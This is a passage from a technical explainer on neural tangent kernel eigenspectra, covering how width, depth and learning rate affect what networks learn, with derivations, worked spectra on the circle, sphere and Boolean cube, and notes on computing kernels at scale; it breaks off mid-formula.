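# Neural tangent kernel eigenspectra: how width, depth and learning rate change what a network learns

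## What the neural tangent kernel is and how its eigenvalues set the pace of learning

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is a function of two inputs that describes how a neural network's outputs change during training. A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output using a long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters a little at a time until the outputs come close to known answers. Every input shares the same parameters, so a change that corrects the output on one input also shifts the output on others, and the NTK measures by how much. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced the NTK in *Neural Tangent Kernel* and proved that it hardly changes during training in extremely wide networks. For such a network, one can predict which parts of a task it will learn in ten steps and which in ten million, using little more than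 the eigenvalues of a matrix. Real networks follow these predictions only approximately, and some barely at all, but the calculation is still a natural starting point for studying the effects of width, depth and learning rate.

The theory is simplest for fully connected networks. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases and applies a fixed nonlinear function, called the activation, to each result. A common activation is the ReLU, max(0, z). Width is the number of units in a hidden layer (one between the input and output). Depth is the number of layers.

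### From one training step to a set of modes

Take n training inputs x₁, …, xₙ with target values y₁, …, yₙ, and write f(x) for the network's output. The residual r is the list of current errors f(xᵢ) − yᵢ, and the loss is (1/2n)Σrᵢ². Gradient descent moves every parameter against the slope of the loss, by a distance proportional to the learning rate η. Let J be the matrix of slopes ∂f(xᵢ)/∂θₚ, with one row per training input and one column per parameter θₚ. The chain rule gives Jᵀr/n as the gradient of the loss, so a single step is

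θ ← θ − (η/n) Jᵀr.

If the step is small, the outputs respond almost linearly, and they change by J times the change in θ. This is the linearisation on which everything else rests. Substituting the step into it shows that the outputs change by −(η/n) JJᵀr. The matrix JJᵀ is the NTK on the training set, and its entries are

Θ(x, x′) = Σₚ (∂f(x)/∂θₚ)(∂f(x′)/∂θₚ),

the inner product of the parameter gradients at two inputs. The targets stay put, so the residual moves exactly as the outputs do:

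r ← (I − ηΘ/n) r.

Θ/n is a symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues, so it has n perpendicular eigenvectors with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λₙ ≥ 0. An eigenvector is a pattern of errors across the training set that a step rescales without altering its shape. Together with its eigenvalue it makes up a mode. Each step multiplies the error along mode i by (1 − ηλᵢ), whatever the other modes are doing, and t steps multiply it by (1 − ηλᵢ)ᵗ. With infinitely small steps this becomes e^(−λᵢt), the form in which Jacot and colleagues state it. (Eigenvalues here always belong to Θ/n. Papers that sum the loss over examples instead of averaging it work with Θ itself, and their eigenvalues are n times larger.)

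Suppose there are three modes with eigenvalues 1, 0.1 and 0.001, and η = 1.

| Eigenvalue | Factor per step | Steps to shrink the error tenfold | Error left after 22 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 (the error vanishes) | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | about 22 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | about 2,301 | 98% |

If the error starts out equal in all three modes, the loss falls by two thirds in the first 22 steps and then seems to stall, because almost all of the remaining error is in the third mode. A higher learning rate would not help much, since training diverges above 2/λ₁, which is 2 here. If neither the target nor the network's initial output had a component along the third mode, 22 steps would be nearly enough. Predicting how long training takes therefore requires the target coefficients, which are the components of the target along the modes, as well as the eigenvalues.

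A step also changes the output at an input x outside the training set, by −(η/n)Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ)rᵢ. Jacot and colleagues showed that if the kernel stays fixed and training runs to the end, the network's prediction, averaged over random starting parameters, equals that of kernel regression. This statistical method predicts with a weighted sum of the values Θ(x, xᵢ). The kernel therefore determines how the network predicts at new inputs, as well as how fast it fits the training points.

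### The kernel of an infinitely wide network

The residual update holds for any small step, but using it for a whole training run requires Θ to stay roughly constant, which can happen in a very wide network. A tutorial by RBC Borealis, the AI research institute of the Royal Bank of Canada, explains why using the example of a network with one hidden layer of m units, a smooth activation and an output scaled by 1/√m. As m grows, the second derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters shrink like 1/√m, while the length of the gradient stays about the same. Each parameter also moves by only about 1/√m during training. A wide network therefore reaches its targets with little change in its gradients, so Θ stays roughly constant.

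The kernel of one actual network at one moment of training is the empirical NTK, and it depends on the random initial parameters. The infinite-width NTK does not, and one can compute it layer by layer. The recursion of Jacot and colleagues tracks two quantities, the covariance Σ of a layer's values on two inputs and the kernel Θ:

Σ⁽¹⁾(x, x′) = x·x′/d + β²

Σ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾(x, x′) = E[σ(u)σ(v)] + β²

Θ⁽¹⁾(x, x′) = Σ⁽¹⁾(x, x′)

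Θ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾(x, x′) = Θ⁽ˡ⁾(x, x′) · E[σ′(u)σ′(v)] + Σ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾(x, x′)

Here d is the input dimension, β sets the strength of the biases, σ is the activation and σ′ is its derivative. The pair (u, v) is Gaussian with mean zero and covariances given by Σ⁽ˡ⁾ at x and x′. In the last line, the first term comes from training all the earlier layers and the second from training the layer just added.

For ReLU, both averages have closed forms. Let γ be the angle whose cosine is the correlation of u and v. Then E[σ(u)σ(v)] is the product of the two standard deviations times [sin γ + (π − γ) cos γ]/2π, and E[σ′(u)σ′(v)] is (π − γ)/2π. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (Bahri, Hanin and colleagues, 2023) uses the first formula for the covariance recursion.

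In a simple example, a network with one hidden layer and no biases learns from two inputs, both unit vectors. Doubling both averages, as *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (Ganguli and Constantinescu, 2026) does to keep each variance at 1, gives Θ(x, x) = 2. If the inputs are at right angles, Θ(x, x′) = 1/π ≈ 0.32, and the eigenvalues of Θ/2 are 1.16 and 0.84. If they are only 10 degrees apart, Θ(x, x′) ≈ 1.92 and the eigenvalues are 1.96 and 0.042. The larger eigenvalue corresponds to the error that the two inputs share and the smaller one to the error by which they differ, so at 10 degrees the network learns the common part of the two targets about 46 times as fast as their difference.

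Jacot and colleagues proved two theorems about the recursion. The first is that, as the hidden widths go to infinity one after another, the empirical NTK of a randomly initialised network converges in probability to the kernel that the recursion gives, for any activation with bounded slope. The second is that the kernel then stays at that limit over any finite stretch of training, provided that the training steps are infinitely small and the activation also has a bounded second derivative. ReLU does not meet the second-derivative condition, though Jacot and colleagues thought the condition could be dropped.

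Later work has filled some of the gaps. *The asymptotic spectrum of the Hessian of DNN throughout training* (2019) credits Arora and colleagues with extending the result to unlimited training time for squared loss. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) covers ordinary gradient descent with all widths growing together. If the smallest eigenvalue is positive and the learning rate is below 2/(λ₁ + λₙ), the network's outputs stay within a distance of order 1/√m of the linearised network's throughout training.

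Jacot and colleagues proved that the smallest eigenvalue is positive when the inputs are distinct points on a sphere, the network has at least one hidden layer and the activation is not a polynomial. An infinitely wide network of this kind will therefore eventually fit any targets on its training set, but this can take many steps. In 2018 the same researchers measured the spectrum for 512 handwritten digits from MNIST, on a network of width 10,000. The top three eigenvalues were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. At η = 1, shrinking the error tenfold takes about 49 steps in the first mode, which is nearly a constant function, and about 2,131 in the second.

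They then set a target that differed from the network's initial output along the second mode only. The widest networks followed the predicted exponential closely. Narrower ones deviated from it and converged faster, probably because their kernel grew during training. In *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment*, Baratin, George and colleagues (2020) later measured much larger growth in an ordinary image classifier, where the largest and the average eigenvalue both rose more than a hundredfold. They also proved that even when the kernel changes, each step still changes the output along a mode, to first order, in proportion to η times that mode's current eigenvalue. The formula therefore holds at each step, but one cannot use the initial kernel alone to predict later steps.

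### Spectral bias

The example of the two neighbouring inputs is a small case of spectral bias, the tendency to learn modes with large eigenvalues first. *Spectral methods* (2026) gives the usual description, that deep networks learn the low-frequency components of a target much faster than the high-frequency ones, and discusses experiments on the effect by Rahaman and colleagues. The link to the kernel is most direct for inputs spread evenly over a circle, where the modes are sine and cosine waves and the eigenvalues fall as the frequency rises. According to *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026), they fall polynomially for ReLU and exponentially for infinitely smooth activations.

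Frequency is only a proxy for the kernel's eigenvectors, however. *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning* (2026) examines networks that map one function to another. In some of these networks, each eigenvector is a single sine wave, so each frequency has its own learning speed. In others, the eigenvectors mix sine waves of neighbouring frequencies, so individual frequencies have no learning speed of their own. The order of learning still follows the eigenvalues, and in that setting it also does so under Adam, a variant of gradient descent that rescales the step for each parameter separately.

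### What belongs to the kernel's function space

As the training set grows, the eigenvectors approach eigenfunctions φ₁, φ₂, …, which have a value at every possible input. Write the target as Σaᵢφᵢ, where the aᵢ are the target coefficients. The function space of the kernel, in full its reproducing kernel Hilbert space or RKHS, consists of the functions for which

Σ aᵢ²/λᵢ

is finite. The sum is the squared norm of the function, and one can read it as a price. A given amount of a mode costs more the smaller its eigenvalue is.

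Fast eigenvalue decay makes the space small because dividing by smaller eigenvalues makes the later modes' terms in the sum larger. Compare two kernels with the same eigenfunctions, one with λᵢ = i⁻² and the other with λᵢ = i⁻⁴, and a target with aᵢ = i⁻². Under the first kernel, the sum is Σi⁻², which converges. Under the second, every term equals 1, so the sum diverges and the target falls outside the space. If a mode's eigenvalue is zero, no function in the space can include that mode. *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels* (2019) identifies such zeros in the two-layer ReLU kernel without biases and notes that adding a bias may remove them.

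On familiar domains, the condition amounts to smoothness. *Approximation Results for Gradient Descent trained Neural Networks* (2023) shows that on the unit sphere in d dimensions, the function space of the ReLU kernel with biases is the Sobolev space of order d/2 (loosely, the set of functions with d/2 square-integrable derivatives). For a space of functions with s derivatives on a d-dimensional region, the eigenvalues decay with exponent 2s/d (*Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks*, 2024), so faster decay requires smoother functions. The data distribution changes the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions but not the space itself (*An Empirical Analysis of the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels*, 2022).

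This space differs from the set of functions that a network can represent with some choice of parameters, and from the set that it will learn with the time and data available. Three examples show the differences.

A single ReLU unit is about the smallest possible network, but on a sphere in three or more dimensions its output lies outside the function space of the infinitely wide network. The output has a crease, so it has fewer than 3/2 derivatives in the Sobolev sense, which is too few for that space.

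The sawtooth of Ganguli and Constantinescu can be represented by a network and lies inside the space, but it is still impractical to learn. A network with L layers of width 2 produces a wave with 2^(L−1) peaks on an interval. They place this wave on the circle, where a function needs only one derivative to belong to the space. With ten layers, the wave's main frequency is 512. The eigenvalue there is smaller than at frequency 1 by a factor of roughly 512², or 262,000, and the number of training steps grows in proportion. Kernel regression also needs a number of examples that grows at least like 4^L. Ganguli and Constantinescu note that ordinary training by gradient descent is also known to fail on this target, even at moderate depth.

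A square wave on the circle, by contrast, lies outside the function space because its coefficients fall too slowly, and no ReLU network can represent it exactly because it jumps. Yet the kernel learns most of it early, since 81% of its variance lies in its lowest frequency. With a fixed budget, then, how much of a target the network learns depends little on whether the target belongs to the space. It depends mainly on how much of the target lies in modes whose eigenvalues are well above 1/(ηt), where t is the number of steps. The amount of data also limits learning, since n examples cannot determine more than n coefficients.

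### Lazy training, feature learning and two ways to scale a network

**Lazy regime.** All the predictions above assume that the kernel stays close to its initial value. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, called this lazy training and attributed it more to the scale of the output than to width. Their criterion for squared loss is that the initial error, times the size of the output's second derivative in the parameters, divided by the square of the first derivative, should be far below 1. Multiplying the output by a factor α multiplies both derivatives by α, so the ratio falls like 1/α as long as the initial output stays bounded. A large enough α therefore makes almost any model lazy, even a narrow one. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, argue that hidden units still change in this regime, because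 the changes in single units vanish with width but their combined size does not.

In **feature learning**, the NTK changes substantially in response to the data. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, define it through the last hidden layer, whose units must each change by an amount that does not vanish as the width grows. They proved that for a broad family of scaling rules, provided training neither blows up nor leaves the function unchanged, the infinite-width limit either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but never both. The theorem covers networks with tanh or a smoothed ReLU, trained for a number of steps that does not grow with width. A finite network can fall between the two cases. Their calculation also largely answers the objection of St-Arnaud and colleagues. In the kernel limit, each of the layer's m units changes by about 1/√m, so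 the vector of these changes has constant length. The layer's activation vector has length about √m, so the relative change still vanishes as the width grows.

A parameterisation here is a rule for how initial weights and learning rates scale with width. The **NTK parameterisation** gives every trainable weight an initial variance of 1, multiplies each layer that takes m inputs from a hidden layer by 1/√m, and keeps the learning rate the same at all widths. In a network with one hidden layer, each hidden unit affects the output through a weight of size 1/√m, so a training step changes the unit by about 1/√m and its contribution to the output by about 1/m. These m changes point the same way, so the output changes by an amount that doesn't shrink with width, even though each unit barely moves. Common software defaults omit the 1/√m factor and use smaller initial weights instead. The survey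 *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) shows that the initial kernel then diverges with width. The learning rate has to shrink like 1/m to compensate, and Yang and Hu found that the limit is again a fixed kernel.

The **maximal update parameterisation (μP)**, also due to Yang and Hu, preserves feature learning as the width m grows. It starts the output weights at size 1/m instead of 1/√m and makes the steps of the input weights m times larger. Each step then changes the hidden units and the output by amounts that do not depend on width. Because the output weights start smaller, the network's initial output tends to zero as width grows. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) restates the rule as a requirement that the spectral norm of every weight matrix, and of every update to it, should scale like √(number of outputs / number of inputs).

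### Which part of the spectrum each setting can change

Depth enters the recursion, so it changes the limiting kernel and all its eigenvalues, but not always the shape of the spectrum. For ReLU networks on the circle, Ganguli and Constantinescu give eigenvalues proportional to D²/k² at frequency k for a kernel of depth D. Extra layers therefore multiply the whole tail by a common factor without changing its rate of decay.

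Width determines how far a finite network's eigenvalues scatter around the limiting spectrum, but it does not affect the limit itself. It also limits the number of nonzero eigenvalues, which cannot exceed the number of parameters. Width and parameterisation together determine how far the spectrum can move during training.

In the lazy regime, the learning rate η scales the speed at which every mode is learned by the same factor and leaves the kernel's eigenvalues unchanged. After t steps, the network has learned the modes with eigenvalues above roughly 1/(ηt), so a larger η lowers this cut-off. The largest eigenvalue limits how large η can be. Once the network learns features, the path of training depends on η, and so do the kernel's eigenvalues and eigenfunctions.

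## Computing a spectrum and expanding the target in its eigenfunctions

On real data, with n inputs and a list y of their targets, the calculation has four steps.

1. Compute the kernel Θ(xᵢ, xⱼ) for every pair of inputs.
2. Divide the matrix by n and find its eigenvalues λᵢ and its unit-length eigenvectors uᵢ.
3. Project the targets on the eigenvectors to get the target coefficients, aᵢ = uᵢ·y/√n.
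4. Plot λᵢ and aᵢ² against i on logarithmic axes, and fit a decay exponent only over the eigenvalues that n points can resolve.

The √n in step 3 rescales each unit-length eigenvector uᵢ, whose entries are about 1/√n, so that the eigenfunction φᵢ has a mean square of 1. The value φᵢ(xⱼ) is therefore √n times the j-th entry of uᵢ. With this scaling, the squared coefficients add up to the mean square of the targets, and aᵢ² divided by that total is the share of the target in mode i. If the network's initial output f₀ is not close to zero, y − f₀ should replace y, because training has to remove that difference.

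Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, did this for 8,000 MNIST digits and the infinite-width kernel of a three-layer network. They treated the 8,000 images as the whole population, each equally likely, so the eigenvectors of the matrix were exactly the eigenfunctions, with no sampling error. Their coefficients are aᵢ/√λᵢ in the notation used here, so coefficients from different papers may need converting before they are compared.

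The kernel in step 1 can come from the closed-form recursion or from the gradients of an actual network. The recursion needs only the inner products between inputs. Yang and Salman (2019) report in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* that for ReLU and the S-shaped activation erf, it takes time proportional to n²L for L layers. For a network of a particular width, or one that has already trained for a while, the kernel must come from the gradients.

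### Several outputs, memory and large networks

A classifier with C classes has C outputs. In the infinite-width limit, the outputs share one kernel and do not influence each other, so one can decompose a single n × n matrix and project each column of labels onto its eigenvectors separately, as Bordelon and colleagues did with the ten digits. In a finite network, a step that corrects one output also changes the others, so the full empirical NTK is an nC × nC matrix, with C² times as many entries as the shared kernel matrix.

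| Data and kernel | Rows | Memory at 8 bytes per entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 10 outputs | 10,000 | 0.8 gigabytes |
| MNIST, one kernel shared by all outputs | 60,000 | 29 gigabytes |
| MNIST, 10 outputs | 600,000 | 2.9 terabytes |
| ImageNet-1k, 1,000 outputs | 1.28 billion | 13.1 exabytes |

The last two memory figures come from Ameli, van der Heide and colleagues (2025), in *Determinant Estimation under Memory Constraints and Neural Scaling Laws*.

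A common shortcut is to differentiate a single output, or the sum of all outputs, which reduces the matrix to n × n. Novak, Sohl-Dickstein and Schoenholz (2022), in *Fast Finite Width Neural Tangent Kernel*, call this a pseudo-NTK and warn that it predicts how well a network trains and generalises less accurately. The kernel for one output is only one diagonal block of the full matrix, so it omits interference between classes. *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel* (2026) computes a separate kernel for each class, which keeps the differences between classes but still omits the interference. Storing the gradients for just one class still takes nP numbers, where P is the number of parameters, or 40 gigabytes in 32-bit precision for 1,000 images and ten million parameters.

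Computing Θ is also slow. The obvious method computes all the gradients and multiplies them together, which takes about n²C²P operations. Novak and colleagues avoid this multiplication by computing Θv for a vector v without writing down Θ. Since Θ = JJᵀ, a backward pass through the network gives Jᵀv, and a forward pass that carries derivatives along gives J(Jᵀv). Repeating this for each output and each pair of inputs takes about n²C passes through the network. For fully connected networks, a pass takes about P operations, so this method reduces the operation count by a factor of C. Convolutional networks reuse each weight at many positions, so a pass takes far more than P operations and the reduction can disappear. Another of their methods uses the repetition inside each layer's derivatives (in a fully connected layer, they are copies of the layer's input). With these methods they computed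 the full 1,000 × 1,000 block of outputs for ImageNet models such as ResNet50, where earlier work had used a pseudo-NTK instead.

Products Θv are also enough for the Lanczos method, which finds the largest eigenvalues iteratively without forming the whole matrix. Sketching instead averages N independent random estimates of the kernel, so the typical error falls like 1/√N. *Convergence and Sketching-Based Efficient Computation of Neural Tangent Kernel Weights* (2025) points out that some estimators that need less computation yield only the trace (the sum of the eigenvalues), not the kernel itself.

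None of these methods works well for the small eigenvalues. Ameli and colleagues built the exact 500,000 × 500,000 matrix for a ResNet50 on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and computed its log-determinant. This is the sum of the logarithms of the eigenvalues, so tiny eigenvalues contribute heavily. The exact calculation took 8.8 days. A Lanczos-based estimate took 1.8 days and was wrong by 55%. Extrapolating from a small subset with a fitted scaling law took an hour and a half and was wrong by 0.02%, but it gives only the log-determinant, not the individual eigenvalues. An exact decomposition on a few thousand inputs is usually the practical way to get the spectrum itself.

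Rounding also limits how small an eigenvalue can be computed accurately. Ameli and colleagues found condition numbers above 10¹² in these matrices, while 32-bit arithmetic keeps about six significant digits and 64-bit arithmetic about fifteen. Forming JJᵀ loses more precision because it squares small numbers. If J has rows (1, ε) and (1, 0), then JJᵀ has entries 1 + ε², 1, 1 and 1. Once ε² is smaller than the rounding error, all four computed entries are equal and the second eigenvalue becomes zero. In 32-bit precision, computed eigenvalues below about a millionth of λ₁ are therefore noise, and some are negative.

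### The circle, worked in full

For a few input distributions one can skip the matrix, because symmetry fixes the eigenfunctions whatever the network's depth. When the inputs spread evenly over the unit circle, the kernel depends only on the angle θ between two inputs, and the eigenfunctions are the constant function and the waves cos kφ and sin kφ, where φ is the position on the circle. The eigenvalue at frequency k is the average of the kernel against a cosine:

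λₖ = (1/π) ∫₀^π κ(θ) cos(kθ) dθ.

Take the two-layer ReLU network without biases, with the same scaling as in the earlier example of two inputs. The recursion, in the form given by Bietti and Bach (2020), in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*, is a sum of two parts. Training the output weights contributes [cos θ (π − θ) + sin θ]/π, and training the input weights contributes cos θ (π − θ)/π. Together they make

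κ(θ) = [2 cos θ (π − θ) + sin θ]/π.

The only integral needed is that of (π − θ) cos mθ from 0 to π, which equals π²/2 for m = 0, 2/m² for odd m, and 0 for even m ≥ 2. The identity 2 cos θ cos kθ = cos (k+1)θ + cos (k−1)θ reduces the first term of κ to this integral with m = k + 1 and m = k − 1.

- If k is even and at least 2, both are odd, and the first term gives 2/(k+1)² + 2/(k−1)². The sine term gives −2/(k² − 1). Adding these and dividing by π² gives λₖ = 2(k² + 3)/[π²(k² − 1)²].
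- If k is odd and at least 3, every piece is zero, so λₖ = 0.
- At k = 1 the case m = 0 appears and λ₁ = 1/2. At k = 0 the result is 6/π².

Kalvankar (2026) derives the same spectrum in *Training Dynamics of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, but scales the network so that every eigenvalue is half as large.

The odd frequencies above 1 are missing because a ReLU unit without a bias doesn't contain them. Since max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2, such a unit is the sum of a linear function, which has only frequency 1 on the circle, and an even function, which takes the same value at opposite points and so has only even frequencies. A two-layer ReLU network without biases therefore cannot produce the missing frequencies at any width or in any training regime.

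A trained bias that starts at zero adds (π − θ)/π to the kernel. The same integral shows that this adds 1/2 to the eigenvalue at frequency 0 and 2/(π²k²) to the eigenvalue at each odd frequency k. The eigenvalues at the other even frequencies don't change.

| Frequency | Eigenvalue without bias | Eigenvalue with trained bias | Steps to shrink the error tenfold (with bias, η = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
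| 0 | 0.608 | 1.108 | about 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.703 | about 2 |
| 2 | 0.158 | 0.158 | about 13 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.0225 | about 101 |
| 4 | 0.0171 | 0.0171 | about 133 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.0081 | about 283 |
| 6 | 0.0065 | 0.0065 | about 356 |

Each frequency from 1 upwards has two modes, a sine and a cosine, so its eigenvalue counts twice in any sum over modes. Counted this way, the eigenvalues should sum to κ(0), which is 2 without the bias, so the sum is a good check on any numerical spectrum. Here the constant mode and the first two frequencies account for 96% of it.

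The square wave from the previous section shows why the bias matters. It contains only odd frequencies, with 81% of its variance at frequency 1, 9% at frequency 3 and 3% at frequency 5. Without a bias, the network can learn only the frequency 1 component, however much data and training time it gets. With a bias, it learns the frequency 3 component in about a hundred steps. In the eigenvalues, the missing bias shows up only as a few zeros in the tail, and one has to expand the target to see that they matter.

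### Spheres, and two ways to count decay

On the unit sphere in d dimensions the eigenfunctions are spherical harmonics, polynomials whose degree k plays the role of frequency. Bietti and Bach give the eigenvalue as

λₖ = c ∫₋₁¹ κ(arccos t) Pₖ(t) (1 − t²)^((d−3)/2) dt,

where Pₖ is the Legendre polynomial of degree k in d dimensions, equal to 1 at t = 1, and c makes the weight (1 − t²)^((d−3)/2) integrate to 1. Bordelon and colleagues evaluate the integral numerically with a quadrature rule made for this weight.

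All harmonics of one degree share an eigenvalue, and there are many of them:

N(d, k) = [(2k + d − 2)/k] · (k + d − 3 choose d − 2).

The number of modes of degree k is 2 on the circle and 2k + 1 on the ordinary sphere, and for large k it grows like k^(d−2). The number of modes up to degree k therefore grows like k^(d−1). If i numbers the modes one by one in order of degree, then k grows like i^(1/(d−1)), so an eigenvalue that decays with frequency as k^(−b) has decay exponent a = b/(d − 1) in i. For the two-layer ReLU kernel b = d, leaving aside the degrees where the eigenvalue is zero, so the eigenvalues decay as i^(−d/(d−1)).

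| Input dimension d | Decay by frequency | Decay exponent a |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | k⁻² | 2 |
| 3 | k⁻³ | 1.5 |
| 10 | k⁻¹⁰ | 1.11 |
| 784 | k⁻⁷⁸⁴ | 1.001 |

Papers nearly always call both numbers "the eigenvalue decay", and confusing them leads to large errors. In ten dimensions, going ten times further down the list of modes reduces the eigenvalue by a factor of about 13, but someone who read k⁻¹⁰ as a decay by mode count would expect a factor of ten billion. The rule 2s/d from the previous section gives the same answer if we replace d with the sphere's dimension, d − 1, and set s to d/2, the number of derivatives the functions have. As d grows, the exponent falls towards 1 but never reaches it; at exactly 1, the sum of the eigenvalues would be infinite. High-dimensional inputs are hard for this kernel because each degree has so many modes, even though the decay exponent looks mild.

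### Monomials on the Boolean cube

For inputs made of d entries that are each +1 or −1, all combinations being equally likely, Yang and Salman proved that the eigenfunctions of any fully connected network's kernel are the monomials, products of distinct entries such as x₁x₃. The eigenvalue depends only on the number of factors k, and there are (d choose k) monomials of that degree. It is an ordinary average,

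λₖ = E[x₁x₂⋯xₖ · κ(arccos x̄)],

where x̄ is the mean of the d entries. Since κ takes only d + 1 different values here, the average reduces to a short sum, which is why Yang and Salman prefer the cube to the sphere for calculations.

Their example of an expansion is the majority vote of three entries, which equals (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2. Three quarters of its variance is in degree 1 and one quarter in degree 3. With the two-layer kernel above and inputs scaled to unit length, κ takes the values 2, 0.706, 0.039 and 0 as the number of −1 entries goes from zero to three. The eigenvalue is (2 + 0.706 − 0.039 − 0)/8 = 1/3 for degree 1 and (2 − 3 × 0.706 + 3 × 0.039 − 0)/8 = 0 for degree 3. This is the same parity gap as on the circle, and it means that a network without biases can't learn the degree-3 term. A trained bias raises the two eigenvalues to 0.485 and 0.044, so the network can learn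 the degree-3 term, but about eleven times more slowly than the degree-1 terms.

Yang and Salman also proved that in high dimensions, inputs drawn from the cube, the sphere or a Gaussian give nearly the same leading eigenvalues. If the kernel is written as a function of the cosine between two inputs, then for a fixed degree k, dᵏλₖ approaches that function's k-th derivative at zero as the dimension d grows. This gives λ₀ ≈ 1/π and λ₁ ≈ 1/d for the two-layer kernel without biases, with no integral or sum to compute.

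### What a sample can resolve

Random points do not reproduce the exact spectrum, and the circle makes it possible to see by how much. Kalvankar tested the sampled matrix Θ/n against sampled waves and proved that the result averages

(1 − 1/n) λₖ + Θ(x, x)/n

instead of λₖ. The extra term arises because sampled waves are not quite perpendicular, so a weak mode picks up some strength from the strong ones. With a trained bias Θ(x, x) = 3, and 1,000 points add 0.003, almost as much as the true eigenvalue at frequency 8 (0.0034). Without the bias, the same test would give frequency 3 a strength of 0.002, although its eigenvalue is exactly zero.

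Around this average, the random error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Kalvankar's bound on the error is the same for every mode in a fixed low-frequency set, so it matters much more for an eigenvalue of 0.005 than for one of 0.5. To measure the effect, Kalvankar took a set of low frequencies whose eigenvalues spanned a factor of about 330 and rescaled the sampled kernel by the predicted eigenvalues. If the predictions had been perfect, the rescaled kernel would have had a condition number of 1. It was 2.27 with 1,024 points, 1.36 with 4,096 and 1.10 with 32,768. A thousand points is therefore rather few, even for a one-dimensional input and a modest range of eigenvalues.

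In higher dimensions the number of modes becomes the main obstacle. On the sphere in ten dimensions, degrees 0 to 4 have 1, 10, 54, 210 and 660 modes, 935 in total. A sample of 1,000 points therefore reaches degree 4 at best, and its eigenvalues plot as a staircase with five steps, through which one can draw a line of almost any slope. Yang and Salman make a similar point about images with 576 pixels, for which degree 5 alone has about 5 × 10¹¹ modes, against roughly 1.5 × 10⁷ images in ImageNet. By the same count degree 3 has about 32 million modes, so a sample the size of ImageNet would not reach the end of degree 3 if the inputs were evenly spread. Real images are far from evenly spread, and their spectra fall off more smoothly, but an exponent fitted to those spectra describes the measured range and need not hold for smaller eigenvalues.

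A simple check is to repeat the calculation on half of the data and keep only the eigenvalues on which the two spectra agree. They always disagree at the end of the list, because an n × n matrix has only n eigenvalues while the true spectrum continues. Where neighbouring eigenvalues are close, sampling mixes their eigenvectors, so the individual squared target coefficients aᵢ² fluctuate from sample to sample. Sums of aᵢ² over a group of neighbouring modes are steadier.

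### Kernel–target alignment

Sometimes one number is enough, for instance to compare several architectures on the same labels. Kernel–target alignment, yᵀΘy/(‖y‖²‖Θ‖), can be written in terms of the spectrum and the target coefficients as

Σ λᵢaᵢ² / (Σ aᵢ² · √(Σ λᵢ²)).

The alignment lies between 0 and 1 and is large when the target sits in the top modes. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) computes the numerator without the kernel matrix, using the fact that yᵀΘy is the squared length of Σ yᵢ∇f(xᵢ), the label-weighted sum of the gradients, which takes a single backward pass. One can estimate the norm in the denominator by averaging ‖Θv‖² over a few vectors v of random signs, because its expected value is ‖Θ‖². Since Θ is a sum of one term per layer, the same calculation works for each layer separately, and Baratin and colleagues used this to track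 each layer's alignment during training.

The same 2021 paper proves that the squared norm of a target in the kernel's function space is at least (Σ aᵢ²)²/Σ λᵢaᵢ². One backward pass therefore gives a lower bound on the squared norm. The bound can be very loose. For the square wave and the circle kernel without a bias, it is 2.5, while the squared norm is infinite.

Alignment has the same weakness. With that kernel, the square wave scores 0.42 and the wave cos 2φ scores only 0.16, yet training fits cos 2φ completely and never fits the last 19% of the square wave. The top few eigenvalues dominate the score, so it barely reflects the tail of the spectrum. On real data the top mode is often close to a constant function, so labels score well just by having a nonzero mean. It is best to subtract the mean before computing alignment.

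### What measured spectra look like

The term "effective rank" is used for two different summaries of a measured spectrum. One divides the sum of the eigenvalues by the largest. The other, which Baratin and colleagues use, divides each eigenvalue by the sum, computes the entropy of the resulting shares and takes its exponential. For the circle kernel without a bias, the effective rank is 3.3 by the first definition and about 5.4 by the second, so figures from different papers are comparable only if they use the same definition. Both values are small because a few modes account for most of the sum of the eigenvalues.

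The data partly explain the large top eigenvalue. *Characterizing the Spectrum of the NTK via a Power Series Expansion* (2022) proves that the first kind of effective rank, for the part of the kernel that comes from inner-layer weights, is at most a multiple of that of the matrix of inner products between the inputs. If the inputs share one dominant direction, as uncentred images do, we should expect a large top eigenvalue from the data alone.

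In 2020 Baratin and colleagues tracked a VGG19, a 19-layer convolutional network, during training on CIFAR-10 and found that the effective rank dropped early. When many of the labels were random, a low effective rank coincided with high test accuracy.

Later measurements looked at the whole distribution. Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025), in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, computed every eigenvalue for three convolutional networks: VGG11 (9.2 million parameters), ResNet9 (4.8 million) and ResNet18 (11.1 million). They used 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images and all ten outputs, a matrix of 10,000 rows, because in their view none of the available approximations is good enough for plotting a spectrum. At initialisation, an inverse-gamma law fitted the eigenvalues of all three networks well. In this law the density of eigenvalues at λ is proportional to

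λ^(−α) e^(−β/λ),

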